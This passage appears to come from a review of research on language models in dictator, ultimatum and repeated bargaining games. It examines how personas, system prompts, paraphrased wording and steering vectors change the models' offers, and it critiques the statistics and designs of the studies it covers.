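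The human α of 0.42 therefore measures the dislike of having less, but Cook and colleagues compare it with the models' dislike of having more. The correct human figure for that comparison is 0.29. Their human β of 0.49 matches neither average. Correcting the labels strengthens the paper's conclusion about the dislike of having more, because the models' estimates are further above 0.29 than above 0.42.

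A more serious problem is that offers in this game can't determine all the parameters. The method assumes that a dictator picks each offer with a probability proportional to exp(v/λ), where λ (lambda) measures how random the choices are. Below one half, v changes by 2α − 1 for each unit added to p. Above one half, it changes by −(1 + 2β). The probabilities depend only on these two slopes divided by λ:

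(2α − 1) / λ and (1 + 2β) / λ

Two numbers are not enough to determine three unknowns. Phi 4's published estimates are about 1.48 for α, 1.82 for β and 0.31 for λ. Values of 0.99, 0.66 and 0.16 would predict the same offers, up to rounding, but would describe a player who dislikes inequality much less and chooses less randomly.

The dislike of having less than the other player is hard to estimate in the dictator game. A dictator ends up with less only by offering more than half, which also loses them money. Someone who likes money will avoid such offers whether or not they mind being behind, so avoiding them reveals little about envy.

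Part of the conclusion still holds. Whatever the value of λ, offers can cluster around one half in this formula only if the dislike of having more is above 0.5, which is higher than the human average of 0.29. The exact estimates mean little, however, and if some models responded as if a rejection could hurt them, even the 0.5 partly reflects caution rather than a dislike of having more.

### People assembled at random

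NVIDIA's invented Americans have realistic combinations of features, which makes the effects of those features hard to separate. In *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, Ma (2024) instead drew every feature at random. Each persona had an age between 20 and 60, a sex, one of three levels of education, a marital status, a race, an income, an occupation, an industry and one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. Since sex and income were drawn independently, a difference between male and female personas can't come from a difference in their incomes, but this method also produces some unlikely people.

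Ma had GPT-4o and nine open models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3 families play the game 10,000 times each, and later added a version of DeepSeek-R1 as a check. Both players started with the same amount, and the dictator received between $10 and $100 extra. In some games the dictator could only give money, and in others it could also take money from the recipient. The recipient was a friend, a stranger, or a stranger the dictator would meet afterwards.

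The models also had to work out the final payoffs, and Ma discarded every answer with an arithmetic mistake. This left 96% of the answers from Llama 3.1 70B but only 5% from the smaller Qwen model. The remaining answers may not be typical, because the payoffs are easier to calculate when the dictator gives nothing than when it gives an awkward amount such as $37.

For each feature, Ma checked whether its effect had the same direction as in research on people. The table counts the 11 models.

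| Feature | Finding in people | Same direction | Opposite direction | No clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | More educated people give more | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Sex | Women give more | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Marriage | Married people give more | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Age | Older people give more | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Recipient is a friend | People give more | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Players will meet afterwards | People give more | 9 | 0 | 2 |
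| Dictator can also take | People give less | 8 | 0 | 3 |

The effects of the four persona features went in the same direction as in humans in 14 of 44 cases, compared with 24 of 33 for the three features of the situation. This agrees with Cook and colleagues' finding that the description of the game often matters more than the description of the player. Ma's result on best friends differs from theirs, perhaps because Ma's prompt presented the friend as the recipient of a gift and theirs presented the friend as a customer.

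GPT-4o showed no clear effect of education, sex, marriage or age. Too little data is unlikely to be the reason, since it had more than 9,500 usable answers. The two smallest samples, with 535 and 773 answers, could easily have been too small to reveal real effects. Ma's text and table are also inconsistent in places. For example, the text lists Llama 3.1 70B among the models that matched people on sex, but the table shows no clear effect.

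A match means only that a model's difference goes in the same direction as people's. With thousands of answers, a difference of a fraction of a percentage point can be statistically significant, so a model could count as human-like on education because of a difference of only a few cents. Most of the models also gave either nothing or half, much as GPT-3.5 did in Phelps and Russell's experiment. People do this less consistently. In Engel's data, 36% gave nothing, 17% gave half and 5% gave everything.

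Ma's regressions included occupation and industry only as controls, so they don't show how a secretary's offers differed from a manager's. There is less evidence about occupation than about any of the other features, even though it is one of the most common features in personas.

### When is a difference a stereotype?

How much these matches mean depends on the strength of the human evidence, which Ma reviews. It is strongest for age and sex, where it includes Engel's meta-analysis of dictator games. For education, Ma relies on one dictator game study and research on other kinds of helping. For marriage, the evidence comes from charitable giving and volunteering, so a model whose married personas give less in a dictator game may not be wrong.

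Older people give more in the dictator game, but none of the 11 models reproduced this pattern, and two gave less when assigned older personas. This is the most informative failure because the human pattern is clearest for age, so we would expect models to do best there if they had learned accurate differences between groups.

Studies of people disagree about whether those with higher incomes give a larger or smaller share, but richer personas gave more in five models and less in one. The five models may have learned the simple idea that people who have more can afford to give more. That would be a stereotype, or at least a difference that studies of people haven't established, although the studies that found richer people more generous may turn out to be right.

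The result for sex is harder to judge because a stereotype and an accurate association both predict that women give more. Research that Ma cites found that women are generally more generous than men but less generous when the other player is a close friend or relative. A model that had learned only the stereotype would instead make female personas give more to everyone. Ma's experiment varied both the dictator's sex and the relationship, so its data could test this, but the published analysis estimates the two effects separately.

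Ma suggests that GPT-4o may have ignored the demographic features because of developers' efforts to remove bias. This is plausible, since training that discourages a model from treating men and women differently could also stop it from imitating real differences between them. That would be desirable in an assistant but a drawback in a simulated population. Ma didn't compare models before and after such training, so the explanation remains a guess. It also wouldn't explain the results from Ma's smaller open models, where the effects varied in direction as well as strength.

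Ma ran a second set of trials in which the models, instead of playing as a person with the given features, predicted what that person would do. Such predictions can show whether a model has knowledge of a difference that its offers don't reflect. The predictions were about as inconsistent as the offers. GPT-4o matched people on 4 of 14 features (including the situation and the personality type), compared with 2 when it played. So at least with this wording, neutral play wasn't masking reliable knowledge of these differences.

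### Names, jobs and fictional characters in earlier models

Researchers had tried less detailed personas on older models. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) aimed to simulate a sample of participants instead of one typical person, and used gendered names in the ultimatum game. The newer models they tested reproduced the established human findings for that game. But a model can do this and still be wrong about how men and women differ, because swapping the sexes would leave the overall pattern of offers and rejections much the same.

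In 2024, Mei and colleagues gave ChatGPT occupations as personas. Their human data also came from MobLab, and most of the players were high school and university students, according to Stanford University's *Study finds ChatGPT’s latest bot behaves like humans, only better*. Such data can show how students divide money, but not whether a persona with a particular job plays like people who have that job.

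Abrams (2025), in *Literary characters and GPT-4*, had GPT-4 play the dictator game as 148 literary characters from the 17th to the 21st century. Half of the decisions by 17th-century characters were selfish, compared with 19% for 21st-century ones. An earlier draft, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Behavioral Economics and ChatGPT*, has 41% and 21%, so the size of the decline differed between versions. The draft covers 888 decisions, six for each character.

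Male characters made selfish decisions more often than female ones, 35% of the time against 24%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Behavioral Economics and GPT-4* (2023). For 17th-century characters, the figures were 62% and 20%. The characters also differed in ways other than sex. The traits that stood out in the 17th century were "manipulative", "ambitious" and "ruthless", and playwrights may have given most of the ruthless parts to men. If so, GPT-4 would be imitating the plays accurately, but its decisions would still not show how real men and women divide money.

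It is also difficult to check how well GPT-4 knew the characters. Sex, Drugs and Economics' *GPT-4 tells us how literary characters would play the dictator game* (2025) points out that the article has no results for individual characters, so readers can't see whether Scrooge, for example, kept the money. GPT-4 chose the best-known characters of each century, played the game as them, listed the traits that mattered and rated those traits as good or bad, so the decline in selfishness could come from the books, from what critics have written about them, or from GPT-4's assumptions about how people used to behave.

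## Company system prompts and small changes of wording

Outside experiments, a model usually runs under a company's system prompt, which may give the assistant a name, list its tools and set rules for its answers. Such a prompt assigns the model a role, and it could change how much the model gives away even if it never mentions sharing money. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, tested this in the dictator game.

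### Eight models under eight system prompts

The eight models were DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. Each divided $10 under eight system prompts. One prompt was empty, three were very short, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and four were longer prompts for DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini assistants. The researchers wrote ten neutral wordings of the game by hand and ran each ten times, so every combination of model and system prompt produced up to 100 answers.

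Most models' offers centred on an equal split, whatever the system prompt. When the split was unequal, these models usually gave more than half, and Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money. Qwen, however, kept more for itself.

The short prompts had little effect, except on Mixtral. The DeepSeek prompt made Gemini, GPT, Llama and DeepSeek more generous, and the Grok prompt did the same for Gemini, GPT and Llama. The Claude prompt had no clear effect on any model. Einwiller and colleagues don't discuss the effect of the Gemini prompt.

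The paper's account of two models is inconsistent. It lists Llama among the models that both the DeepSeek and Grok prompts made more generous, but a few sentences later says Llama did not significantly change its splits. It also lists DeepSeek as shifted by its own company's prompt, then says it stayed very close to an equal split in every setting. Both descriptions could be true if the typical answer stayed at half while a minority of answers became more generous. The paper shows the results only as plots, with no table of averages and no statistical test, so its text doesn't show whether this happened.

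The researchers also varied the sum and the unit. Gemini gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". A fair-minded person might divide some of the other units, such as litres of water or kilograms of rice, differently from dollars, but "BTC" and "Bitcoin" mean the same thing. Gemini also became more generous as the sum grew, whereas people tend to become less generous. DeepSeek and Claude hardly reacted to changes in either the sum or the unit.

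### Problems with the evidence

Each model first replied in ordinary language, then converted its own reply into two numbers, the amount it kept and the amount it gave. A small model could easily swap the two, and the error would look like selfishness or generosity. This matters most for comparisons between models, such as the finding that Qwen is more selfish. It matters less for comparisons between system prompts, because the same model converts the replies under every prompt, although a long prompt might change the style of a reply and make it harder to convert. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) used a better method in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, extracting every choice with a single model and checking the results against human readings.

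The models were also small or old. The newest came out in spring 2025, and half date from 2023 or 2024. Judging by the source file names, most of the company prompts were written for versions other than the ones tested. For example, DeepSeek-V3 received a prompt for DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.0 Flash received one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The experiment therefore shows that a long prompt can change offers, but not how much any company's actual product would give.

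The phrase "the Claude prompt" can refer to very different texts. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) compared five system prompts that Anthropic published for its Claude models with leaked versions for the same models. The published versions averaged about 3,100 words and the leaked ones about 20,200, mostly because the leaked ones added instructions for using tools. The researchers could not verify that the leaked texts were accurate or complete.

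### Which sentence changed the offer?

A long system prompt differs from a short one in many ways at once. Patsakis and colleagues sorted the text of 407 company prompts by purpose and found that about 58% of the words concerned tools and procedures, 12% formatting and style, 5% safety policy and 3% the assistant's identity. These shares are rough, since the automatic sorting was right for only 35 of the 48 passages they checked. Still, it is hard to infer a company's values from the dictator's offer, because most of the prompt isn't about values.

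The DeepSeek prompt may have raised offers because it included an instruction about how to treat users, because it told a model from another company that it was DeepSeek, or because it was longer. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by using two system prompts that differ only in the word "generous" or "selfish", so any consistent difference in offers must come from that word. A researcher could test a company prompt by deleting one part at a time and seeing when the increase in offers disappears.

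Experiments with persona prompts need a control for prompt length. In one of the situations tested in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, a 2026 study of cooperation, every persona reversed the choice the model made without a persona. Since they all had this effect, the content of the personas may not have mattered. The study did not include a meaningless passage of the same length, so its results don't show whether the model responded to the persona or to the extra text.

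A system prompt can change a model's answers without removing the differences between models. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well assistants support users' control over their own decisions, tried four system prompts on nine models. The prompts changed the scores, and models in the middle of the ranking changed order, but the gap between the leading models and the rest remained.

### Comparing personas with paraphrases

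If "BTC" and "Bitcoin" can produce different offers, so can two descriptions of the same person. A difference in offers between personas is therefore hard to interpret until we know how much offers change when a researcher rewords one persona without changing its meaning. In the following invented example, a model plays the dictator as a teacher and as a salesperson, with three wordings of each persona.

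| Wording (invented data) | Teacher gives | Salesperson gives | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a …" | 45% | 27% | +18 |
| "Imagine that you work as a …" | 35% | 37% | −2 |
| "Answer as a … would" | 40% | 32% | +8 |
| Average | 40% | 32% | +8 |

The personas differ by 8 points on average, but rewording either one changes its offer by up to 10. A researcher who used only the first wording would report that teachers are much more generous, while the second wording alone would show salespeople to be slightly more generous. As in Ferraz and colleagues' experiment, repeating the same prompts more times would not remove the effect of wording.

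If a study uses one wording for each persona, the difference it reports between personas should therefore exceed the spread between paraphrases of one persona. The largest effects in this literature would probably do so. In Ferraz and colleagues' study, the share of equal offers fell by 74.5 percentage points between D1 and D5, and a faithful paraphrase of D1 seems very unlikely to have that effect. A gap of a few points between male and female personas, or between two occupations, is much less convincing without a comparison to paraphrases.

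The standard can be too strict when a study uses several wordings. Suppose the teacher gave 45%, 35% and 40% as before, but the salesperson gave 37%, 27% and 32%. The averages and spreads would be the same as in the table, yet the teacher would give 8 points more under every wording. Researchers should therefore test all personas with the same wordings and report the difference between personas under each one.

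Testing more wordings also makes the estimate of the average difference more precise. The three differences in the table have a standard deviation of 10 points, so their average has a standard error of 10/√3, or about 5.8, which is too large to rule out zero. With thirty wordings and the same standard deviation, the standard error would be about 1.8, and an average difference of 8 points would be convincing. Someone who deploys a single wording could still see the opposite result, because the individual differences would vary as much as before.

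Einwiller and colleagues met half of this standard, since they reworded the game ten times but used only one version of each company's prompt. Their plots also pool the ten wordings with the ten repetitions, which mixes the effect of wording with ordinary randomness. The problem is most serious for Gemini, which shifted under both the DeepSeek and Grok prompts but was also among the models most sensitive to small changes in the question. Because all eight system prompts were tested with the same ten wordings, the researchers could check whether Gemini's shift appears under each one.

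### How much offers depend on wording

Ma had found that the models' resemblance to people in the dictator game depended on how the prompt was written, with no clear pattern. Dong and colleagues measured this kind of dependence more systematically, though without personas. They wrote 40 descriptions of each of seven games, keeping the payoffs the same. Using a model's answers to some of the descriptions, they fitted a formula that predicts its choices from the amounts at stake. They then compared this formula's predictions for a new description with those of a formula fitted to that description directly.

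Their measure of the mismatch runs from 0, when the two sets of predictions agree, to 1. It averaged 0.05 for choices between lotteries, 0.48 for the ultimatum game and 0.53 for the dictator game. Games about fairness and trust were the least stable, which makes small persona effects harder to detect in them.

The measure sorts predictions into up to 20 groups, so even a small but consistent shift can move many predictions into a different group. A value of 0.53 therefore does not mean that offers changed by 53 percentage points. Averaged over all seven games, the share of variation that the choice of description explained beyond the payoffs was 7.6% when the models answered directly and 3.4% when they reasoned first. In the ultimatum game, however, reasoning increased the mismatch by about a fifth.

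Some of these changes of wording also change the role. One description might call the proposer "Player A" and another "Employee 47". The payoffs are the same, but the model may associate an employee with a boss or a workplace rule. A paraphrase test needs wordings that keep both the role and the payoffs the same, or it will count a real role effect as noise. The currency-trading version of the dictator game, for example, is too different to serve as a paraphrase.

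### Experiments that vary both persona and wording

The closest test in a dictator game is *Interpolative Decoding*, by Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues (2025). They described the high and low ends of a personality trait in a few short sentences, such as "You are honest in your interactions", and shuffled the sentences to vary the prompt without changing its meaning. They also varied the strength of the trait by amplifying the difference between the model's word probabilities under the two descriptions.

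The strength of the trait correlated with the amount given at 0.74 for honesty and humility, 0.49 for agreeableness and −0.03 for emotionality. A linear effect of strength therefore explains about 55%, 24% and almost none of the variation. The rest includes the effect of sentence order, randomness and any nonlinear effect of strength. This comparison favours the persona over wording, because shuffling sentences is a mild form of paraphrase and the range of strengths was extreme. In the paper's formula, a strength of 0 reproduces the high description and −1 the low one, but the experiment used strengths from −30 to 30.

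Persona effects also carry over imperfectly from one wording to another. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one attribute of a persona at a time, such as its tolerance of risk, and measured how the model's preference between two answers changed. They then tested whether patterns estimated under one wording predicted the effects under another. In all six models, patterns estimated afresh from the second wording predicted those effects better than patterns carried over from the first. Changing only the examples in the prompt often weakened the predictions much less. The models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the questions concerned opinions, decisions and social judgements rather than offers of money.

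The direction of an effect may be more dependable than its size. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026), a study of personal advice in 12 languages, tried three wordings of a persona that describes the user's language background. Of 17 features of the advice, 14 changed in the same direction under all three wordings, and the changes in the other three were not statistically significant. The sizes of the changes varied between wordings. Zakazov and colleagues' third-person prompt showed the same pattern.

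*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) uses a design that bargaining researchers could copy. Two language models independently rewrote consumer complaints in the styles of 36 kinds of people, who differed in age, education, social status and where they lived. Each model then decided what remedy its own rewrites deserved, and a third model judged both sets. Because every persona had two versions, Priest could count an effect as a persona effect only if it appeared in both. In the one model that gave probabilities for each remedy, these shared effects accounted for about 1.6% of the variation among versions of the same complaint.

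Complaints written in the style of an older, more educated or higher-status person received slightly better remedies. These differences reappeared in new complaints, but none changed the rate of monetary remedies by more than half a percentage point. Rewording mattered more for an individual, because two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. The personas belonged to the people writing to the model, so these percentages may not apply when the model itself plays a persona.

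Other experiments find much larger persona effects than paraphrase effects. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the assigned persona explained about 90% of the variation in the models' descriptions of themselves and in observers' ratings of them, while the design of the prompt explained less than 1%. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) reports that rewording a demographic prompt changed the simulation's scores by up to 13.3 percentage points. In every case tested, the scores had a wider range across four ways of building the simulated participants, but that range doesn't measure the difference between one persona and another.

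The stable self-descriptions in *Stable Personas* are easier to achieve than a stable offer. A model playing an intense version of a character can describe itself as intense under almost any wording, because the persona nearly supplies the answer. But the model has to infer how much of $10 that character would give away. As with Zakazov and colleagues' personas, good results on a questionnaire don't guarantee good results with money, so a persona needs to pass the paraphrase test in the game itself.

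## Personas and concessions in repeated ultimatum games

Most of the offers described so far came from single-round games. In repeated games, a responder can reject an offer to get a better one later, and a proposer can raise its offer after a rejection. A persona might influence the whole exchange, or it might influence only the opening offer, with later moves depending on the other player's behaviour.

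### What extra rounds change

Researchers use the name "repeated ultimatum game" for two games. In one, the players divide a new sum every round, so each rejection loses that round's money. In the other, they bargain over a single sum until someone accepts or the rounds run out, so a rejection loses the money only in the final round.

Suppose a proposer offers $20 out of a new $100 in each of five rounds, but would offer $30 from then on after one rejection. A responder who always accepts earns 5 × 20 = $100. A responder who rejects the first offer and accepts the rest earns 4 × 30 = $120. Rejecting pays when

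(rounds left) × (increase in the offer) > (offer rejected)

With these numbers, a responder gains money by rejecting in the first two rounds, breaks even in the third and loses money in the last two. So even a purely selfish responder has a reason to refuse low offers early. With a single sum, the same responder loses nothing by rejecting the first four offers, as long as the fifth is at least as good.

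A concession is a change in a player's offer or demand, from one round to the next, that favours the other player. A proposer that offers $20, then $30, then $35 concedes $10 and then $5. A responder that asks for $50 and then for $40 concedes $10. But if the responder can only accept or reject, its concessions can't be observed directly. If it rejects $30 and later accepts $35, the lowest offer it would accept might have fallen, or might have been $35 all along.

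Dollar amounts also don't show how much a player had left to give. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) measures the fraction of the remaining surplus (the gain from trading) that a buyer or seller concedes in each round of haggling over a price. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded 67% per round as a buyer and got 24% of the surplus. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded 43% as a seller and got 73%, but it also closed the fewest deals of any seller. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) scores how rigid a bargainer's concessions are. In one version of its price negotiation, people scored 0.60–0.65, GPT-4o mini scored 0.71 as a seller, and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.04, which suggests that it gave in too early. Because models differ this much, a persona's effect on concessions, like its effect on offers, has to be measured against the same model's baseline.

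### Greedy and fair players over five rounds

In *Simulating Human Strategic Behavior* (Sreedhar and Chilton, 2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played five-round ultimatum games with a new $1 to split each round. The proposer and responder were each either greedy or fair. In one version, a single model wrote a strategy for each player and then simulated all five rounds. In the other, two agents, each with a private biography containing a line such as "Proposer is greedy", wrote their own strategies and exchanged offers and answers. Each pair of personalities played ten times in each version.

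Sreedhar and Chilton judged the runs against rules they drew from research on people. A fair proposer should open with 40 to 60 cents, and a greedy one with less than 50. A fair responder should accept 40 cents or more, while a greedy one should accept only offers above 50. After a rejection, the proposer should raise its offer slightly. A responder who has accepted nothing should lower its threshold, and may abandon it in the fifth round. The table shows the share of runs that followed the rules.

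| Proposer and responder | Separate agents, GPT-4 | Separate agents, GPT-3.5 | Single model, GPT-4 | Single model, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair, fair | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Fair, greedy | 80% | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| Greedy, fair | 90% | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Greedy, greedy | 80% | 70% | 10% | 60% |
| All pairs | 87.5% | 82.5% | 50% | 42.5% |

Each pair had ten runs, so the difference between 80% and 90% is a single run. The overall difference for GPT-4, 35 of 40 runs compared with 20, is too large to be due to chance.

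Most of the errors were in the strategies the models wrote before playing. Proposers' plans were often incomplete. One greedy plan began at 10 cents and added 5 after each rejection, but didn't cover what to do if the responder accepted. Responders' plans often didn't fit the personality. One greedy responder set its threshold at 40 cents and planned to accept as little as 15 in the last round. Sreedhar and Chilton's later version, *Simulating Strategic Reasoning*, suggests that a single model leaves cases out because it has to write two strategies at once. Telling it to plan for both acceptance and rejection did not fix the problem.

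But the greedy responder's 40-cent threshold may not be a mistake. By the formula above, refusing an equal split in the first round pays only if later offers rise by more than 12.5 cents, to over 62.5 cents. A greedy player who doubts they will should take the 50 cents. The 87.5% therefore measures how often the agents behaved as Sreedhar and Chilton expected greedy and fair people to behave, and real greedy people might behave differently. Sreedhar and Chilton also mark each run as right or wrong without reporting the average concession for each personality, so their results can't show whether greedy players conceded less than fair ones.

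### Insults and begging

In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) had models bargain over $100, which player 1 held at the start. Both players could make counteroffers for up to eight turns, and neither got anything without an agreement. In the persona experiment, GPT-4 played both sides, and player 1 never had a persona. Player 2 had no persona, a cunning persona with instructions to get more than its opponent and insult them, or a desperate persona with instructions to fake desperation and beg. They ran 80 games of each version.

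Without a persona, player 2 never got more than half and averaged about $49, so nearly every game must have ended close to an equal split. The cunning player got the larger share in 82% of the games that had a winner, but it also averaged about $49. It did well in some games and got nothing in those that ended without agreement.

Bianchi and colleagues don't give a rate for these failures in their discussion, but the average allows a rough estimate. If the cunning player made $65 in a typical agreement, about a quarter of its games must have failed. If it made $60, about 18% failed. The desperate player also won far more often than the player with no persona. Bianchi and colleagues report that feigning desperation raised payoffs by 20%, but they don't say that this figure comes from the ultimatum game.

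These personas worked by getting concessions from player 1, which had no persona but still gave more than half to an opponent that insulted it or begged. The cunning prompt combines a motive (getting more than the opponent) with a tactic (insults), so we can't tell whether the insults helped or whether the motive alone would have been enough.

Adding a turn changed GPT-4's answers even without a persona. In the ordinary two-turn game, it accepted almost every offer above zero. In a three-turn version, player 2 responds to player 1's proposal with a counteroffer, which player 1 must either accept or reject, leaving both with nothing. The responder in the ordinary game faces the same final choice, yet GPT-4 rejected the counteroffer more often the lower it was. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised the rule for the well-known two-turn game. If so, a persona's effect on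 acceptance in a one-round game may not carry over to longer bargaining.

### Greedy openings and milder settlements

*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) is the closest repetition with newer models. A proposer and a responder, each assigned a greedy, fair or selfless persona, had up to five rounds to agree on how to divide a single sum of $10, and the proposer made every offer. Six models played 2,700 games in total. The newest, OpenAI's o3-mini and a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, date from early 2025, so these results also provide little evidence about current systems.

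Proposers' opening strategies usually matched their personas. Greedy proposers chose a greedy opening in 896 of 899 games, fair proposers a fair one in 848 of 900, and selfless proposers a generous one in 740 of 899. But greedy proposers settled for 60–64% of the money on average, less than the minimum of 70% expected by Yadav and colleagues, who suggest that training models to be cooperative softens extreme personas.

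Concessions could explain part of the same result. Yadav and colleagues expected a greedy proposer to claim 70% in its first offer, but the 60–64% is what it kept at the end. A proposer that opened with a greedy claim of 75% and then conceded 12 points would end up in that range. Concessions probably don't explain everything, because greedy proposers' first offers also missed the expected range by more than fair proposers' did. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare models before and after cooperative training.

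Concessions are clearest in games between two greedy players. Yadav and colleagues expected a greedy responder to hold out for at least 60%, which it cannot get if the proposer keeps 70%. Yet 93.7% of these games ended in agreement, so at least one player must have accepted less than its persona was expected to demand. Judging by the average settlements, the responder gave up more.

Two fair players always agreed, almost always in the first round. Yadav and colleagues call accepting the first offer economically rational, but this is true only when there is no second round. In this game, a responder could reject four offers without penalty and wait for a better one, so the longer negotiations may reflect good bargaining by the responders.

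Part of the paper's original analysis included combinations of persona and strategy that never occurred. In the corrected version, from October 2026, players who followed their persona nearly always came closer to the expected behaviour.

### Does the persona last?

A player could follow its persona in every round, whatever the opponent does. A reactive player, at the other extreme, acts on the opponent's last move, as the theoretical study *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (2026) defines the term. If a model were purely reactive, its persona could influence later rounds only through the opening move and the replies to it.

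Offers alone often can't show whether a persona is fading or the proposer is making a strategic concession. Suppose a fair proposer offers $50 out of $100 in every round, while a greedy one offers $20, then $30 after one rejection and $35 after a second. The difference between their offers shrinks from $30 to $15. The greedy instruction may have lost its influence as the conversation grew, or the proposer may have conceded because keeping $65 is better than getting nothing, as a greedy person would. Testing the proposer against a responder who accepts every offer would help distinguish these explanations. A greedy proposer would then have no reason to raise its offer, so any increase would suggest that the persona was fading.

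Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Kiss up, Kick down*, used such an opponent with the 2024 models GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. The persona was a picture of a fantasy character, and the game had four rounds in which the players took turns proposing. Both models claimed more money when their character looked more aggressive. The paper averages each model's claims over the rounds, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasted. The data could show this, because when the model proposed first, its second proposal followed an acceptance and an equal offer from the opponent, neither of which gave it a reason to concede.

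In a second experiment, two copies of the same model played each other, and each saw both characters. The table shows how much GPT-4o claimed for itself on average.

| GPT-4o's own character | Against the mildest opponent | Against the most aggressive opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Mildest | $57 | $52 |
| Most aggressive | $69 | $64 |

The model's own character changed its claim by about $12, and the opponent's character changed it by about $5. Claude 3 Haiku's claims depended only on its own character until the opponent rejected an offer. After a rejection, its claims were also slightly lower when the opponent looked more aggressive, but the two characters together explained only about 2% of the variation in these claims.

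How long a persona lasts probably depends on the model. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) put one greedy agent into a multi-party negotiation and measured how far its result was from the group's overall welfare in the last round. The distance was 24.9 for Qwen2.5-72B and 12.9 for GPT-4o mini, so the greedy prompt still had a stronger effect on Qwen at the end. Without first-round distances, these figures don't show how much the effect had faded.

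The more recent paper *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* tested personas in a different repeated game. Four small open models each played 20 personas, such as a loyal teacher and a profit-minded car salesman, at two randomness settings, for a total of 160 sessions of 15 rounds. Their opponent was always GPT-4.1 mini with no persona. In each round, both players chose to split or steal. Two splitters earned 3 points each, two stealers earned 1 each, and a player who stole from a splitter took 5 and left the other with nothing. Both players split in about 74% of rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%. Trusting and dutiful personas cooperated most consistently, while the "analytical" group exploited the opponent most often, although it contained only two personas. The model also mattered, since Phi-4 and Ministral split in every round of most sessions. This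 much cooperation makes it hard to tell whether a persona's effect persists across rounds, because a player who copies the opponent's last move and one whose persona is always kind make the same choices against an opponent who always splits. GPT-4.1 mini's prompt also gave it no rule for when to steal, so its behavior may have differed between personas.

Average offers by round can also mislead. When the players bargain over a single sum, games with the most generous offers tend to end first. Suppose half of the greedy proposers open with $40 and the responders accept, while the other half open with $20, are rejected and then offer $30. The average offer is $30 in both rounds, even though every proposer still playing has conceded $10. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing each proposer's second offer with its first.

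## How a word such as "generous" or "selfish" changes the offer inside the model

The experiments described so far compare a model's prompt with its offer. With an open model, which anyone can download and run, researchers can also record and change the steps between the two. They can then test whether a word such as "selfish" lowers an offer by changing a particular part of the model's internal state.

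### From a word to a steering vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a series of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B), each of which updates the numbers using the text that came before. The numbers at each layer are called activations. The model converts the last layer's activations into a probability for every possible next token.

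To see what one word does, a researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ only in that word, records the activations at the same layer and position, and subtracts one list from the other. The difference can serve as a steering vector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such methods, defines this as a direction that shifts the model's output towards a chosen behaviour when someone scales it and adds it to the activations:

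new activations = old activations + strength × steering vector

The following invented example uses three numbers instead of the thousands in a real model.

| | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Generous" prompt | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| "Selfish" prompt | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Difference (the steering vector) | 0 | 4 | −3 |
| Neutral prompt | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Neutral prompt, steered at strength 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 0.5 |

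The first number is the same under both persona prompts, so steering doesn't change it. Steering moves the other two from their neutral values past the generous ones. It can therefore put a model in a state that neither prompt produces. A negative strength would move these two numbers towards their values under the selfish prompt.

The model then finishes its run from the altered activations, and the researcher measures the offer. One way is to average many answers. Zhang and colleagues instead used the model's probabilities for the next token. They took the ten most likely tokens, kept those that were valid amounts, and averaged them, weighted by probability. If "50" has a probability of 60%, "40" has 20% and "0" has 10%, and the rest are not amounts, the average gift is (50 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.2) / 0.9, or about $42. The model might never write "42", so this average summarizes its probabilities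 rather than a typical answer.

### Tracing the two words through Llama

Zhang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B $100 to divide, with a system prompt that called it either "a generous decision maker" or "a selfish decision maker". The average gift was 46.4% in the neutral condition, 49.1% under the generous prompt and 22.1% under the selfish one. "Selfish" therefore lowered giving by 24 percentage points, while "generous" raised it by less than 3. The model was already giving almost half in the neutral condition, and half may be the most it associates with a generous person.

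The difference between the two sets of activations is hard to interpret because each number in it mixes many signals. Zhang and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a very long list. Each feature is a direction that often corresponds to something recognisable, such as a topic or a kind of word. The list for this model has more than 8 million features.

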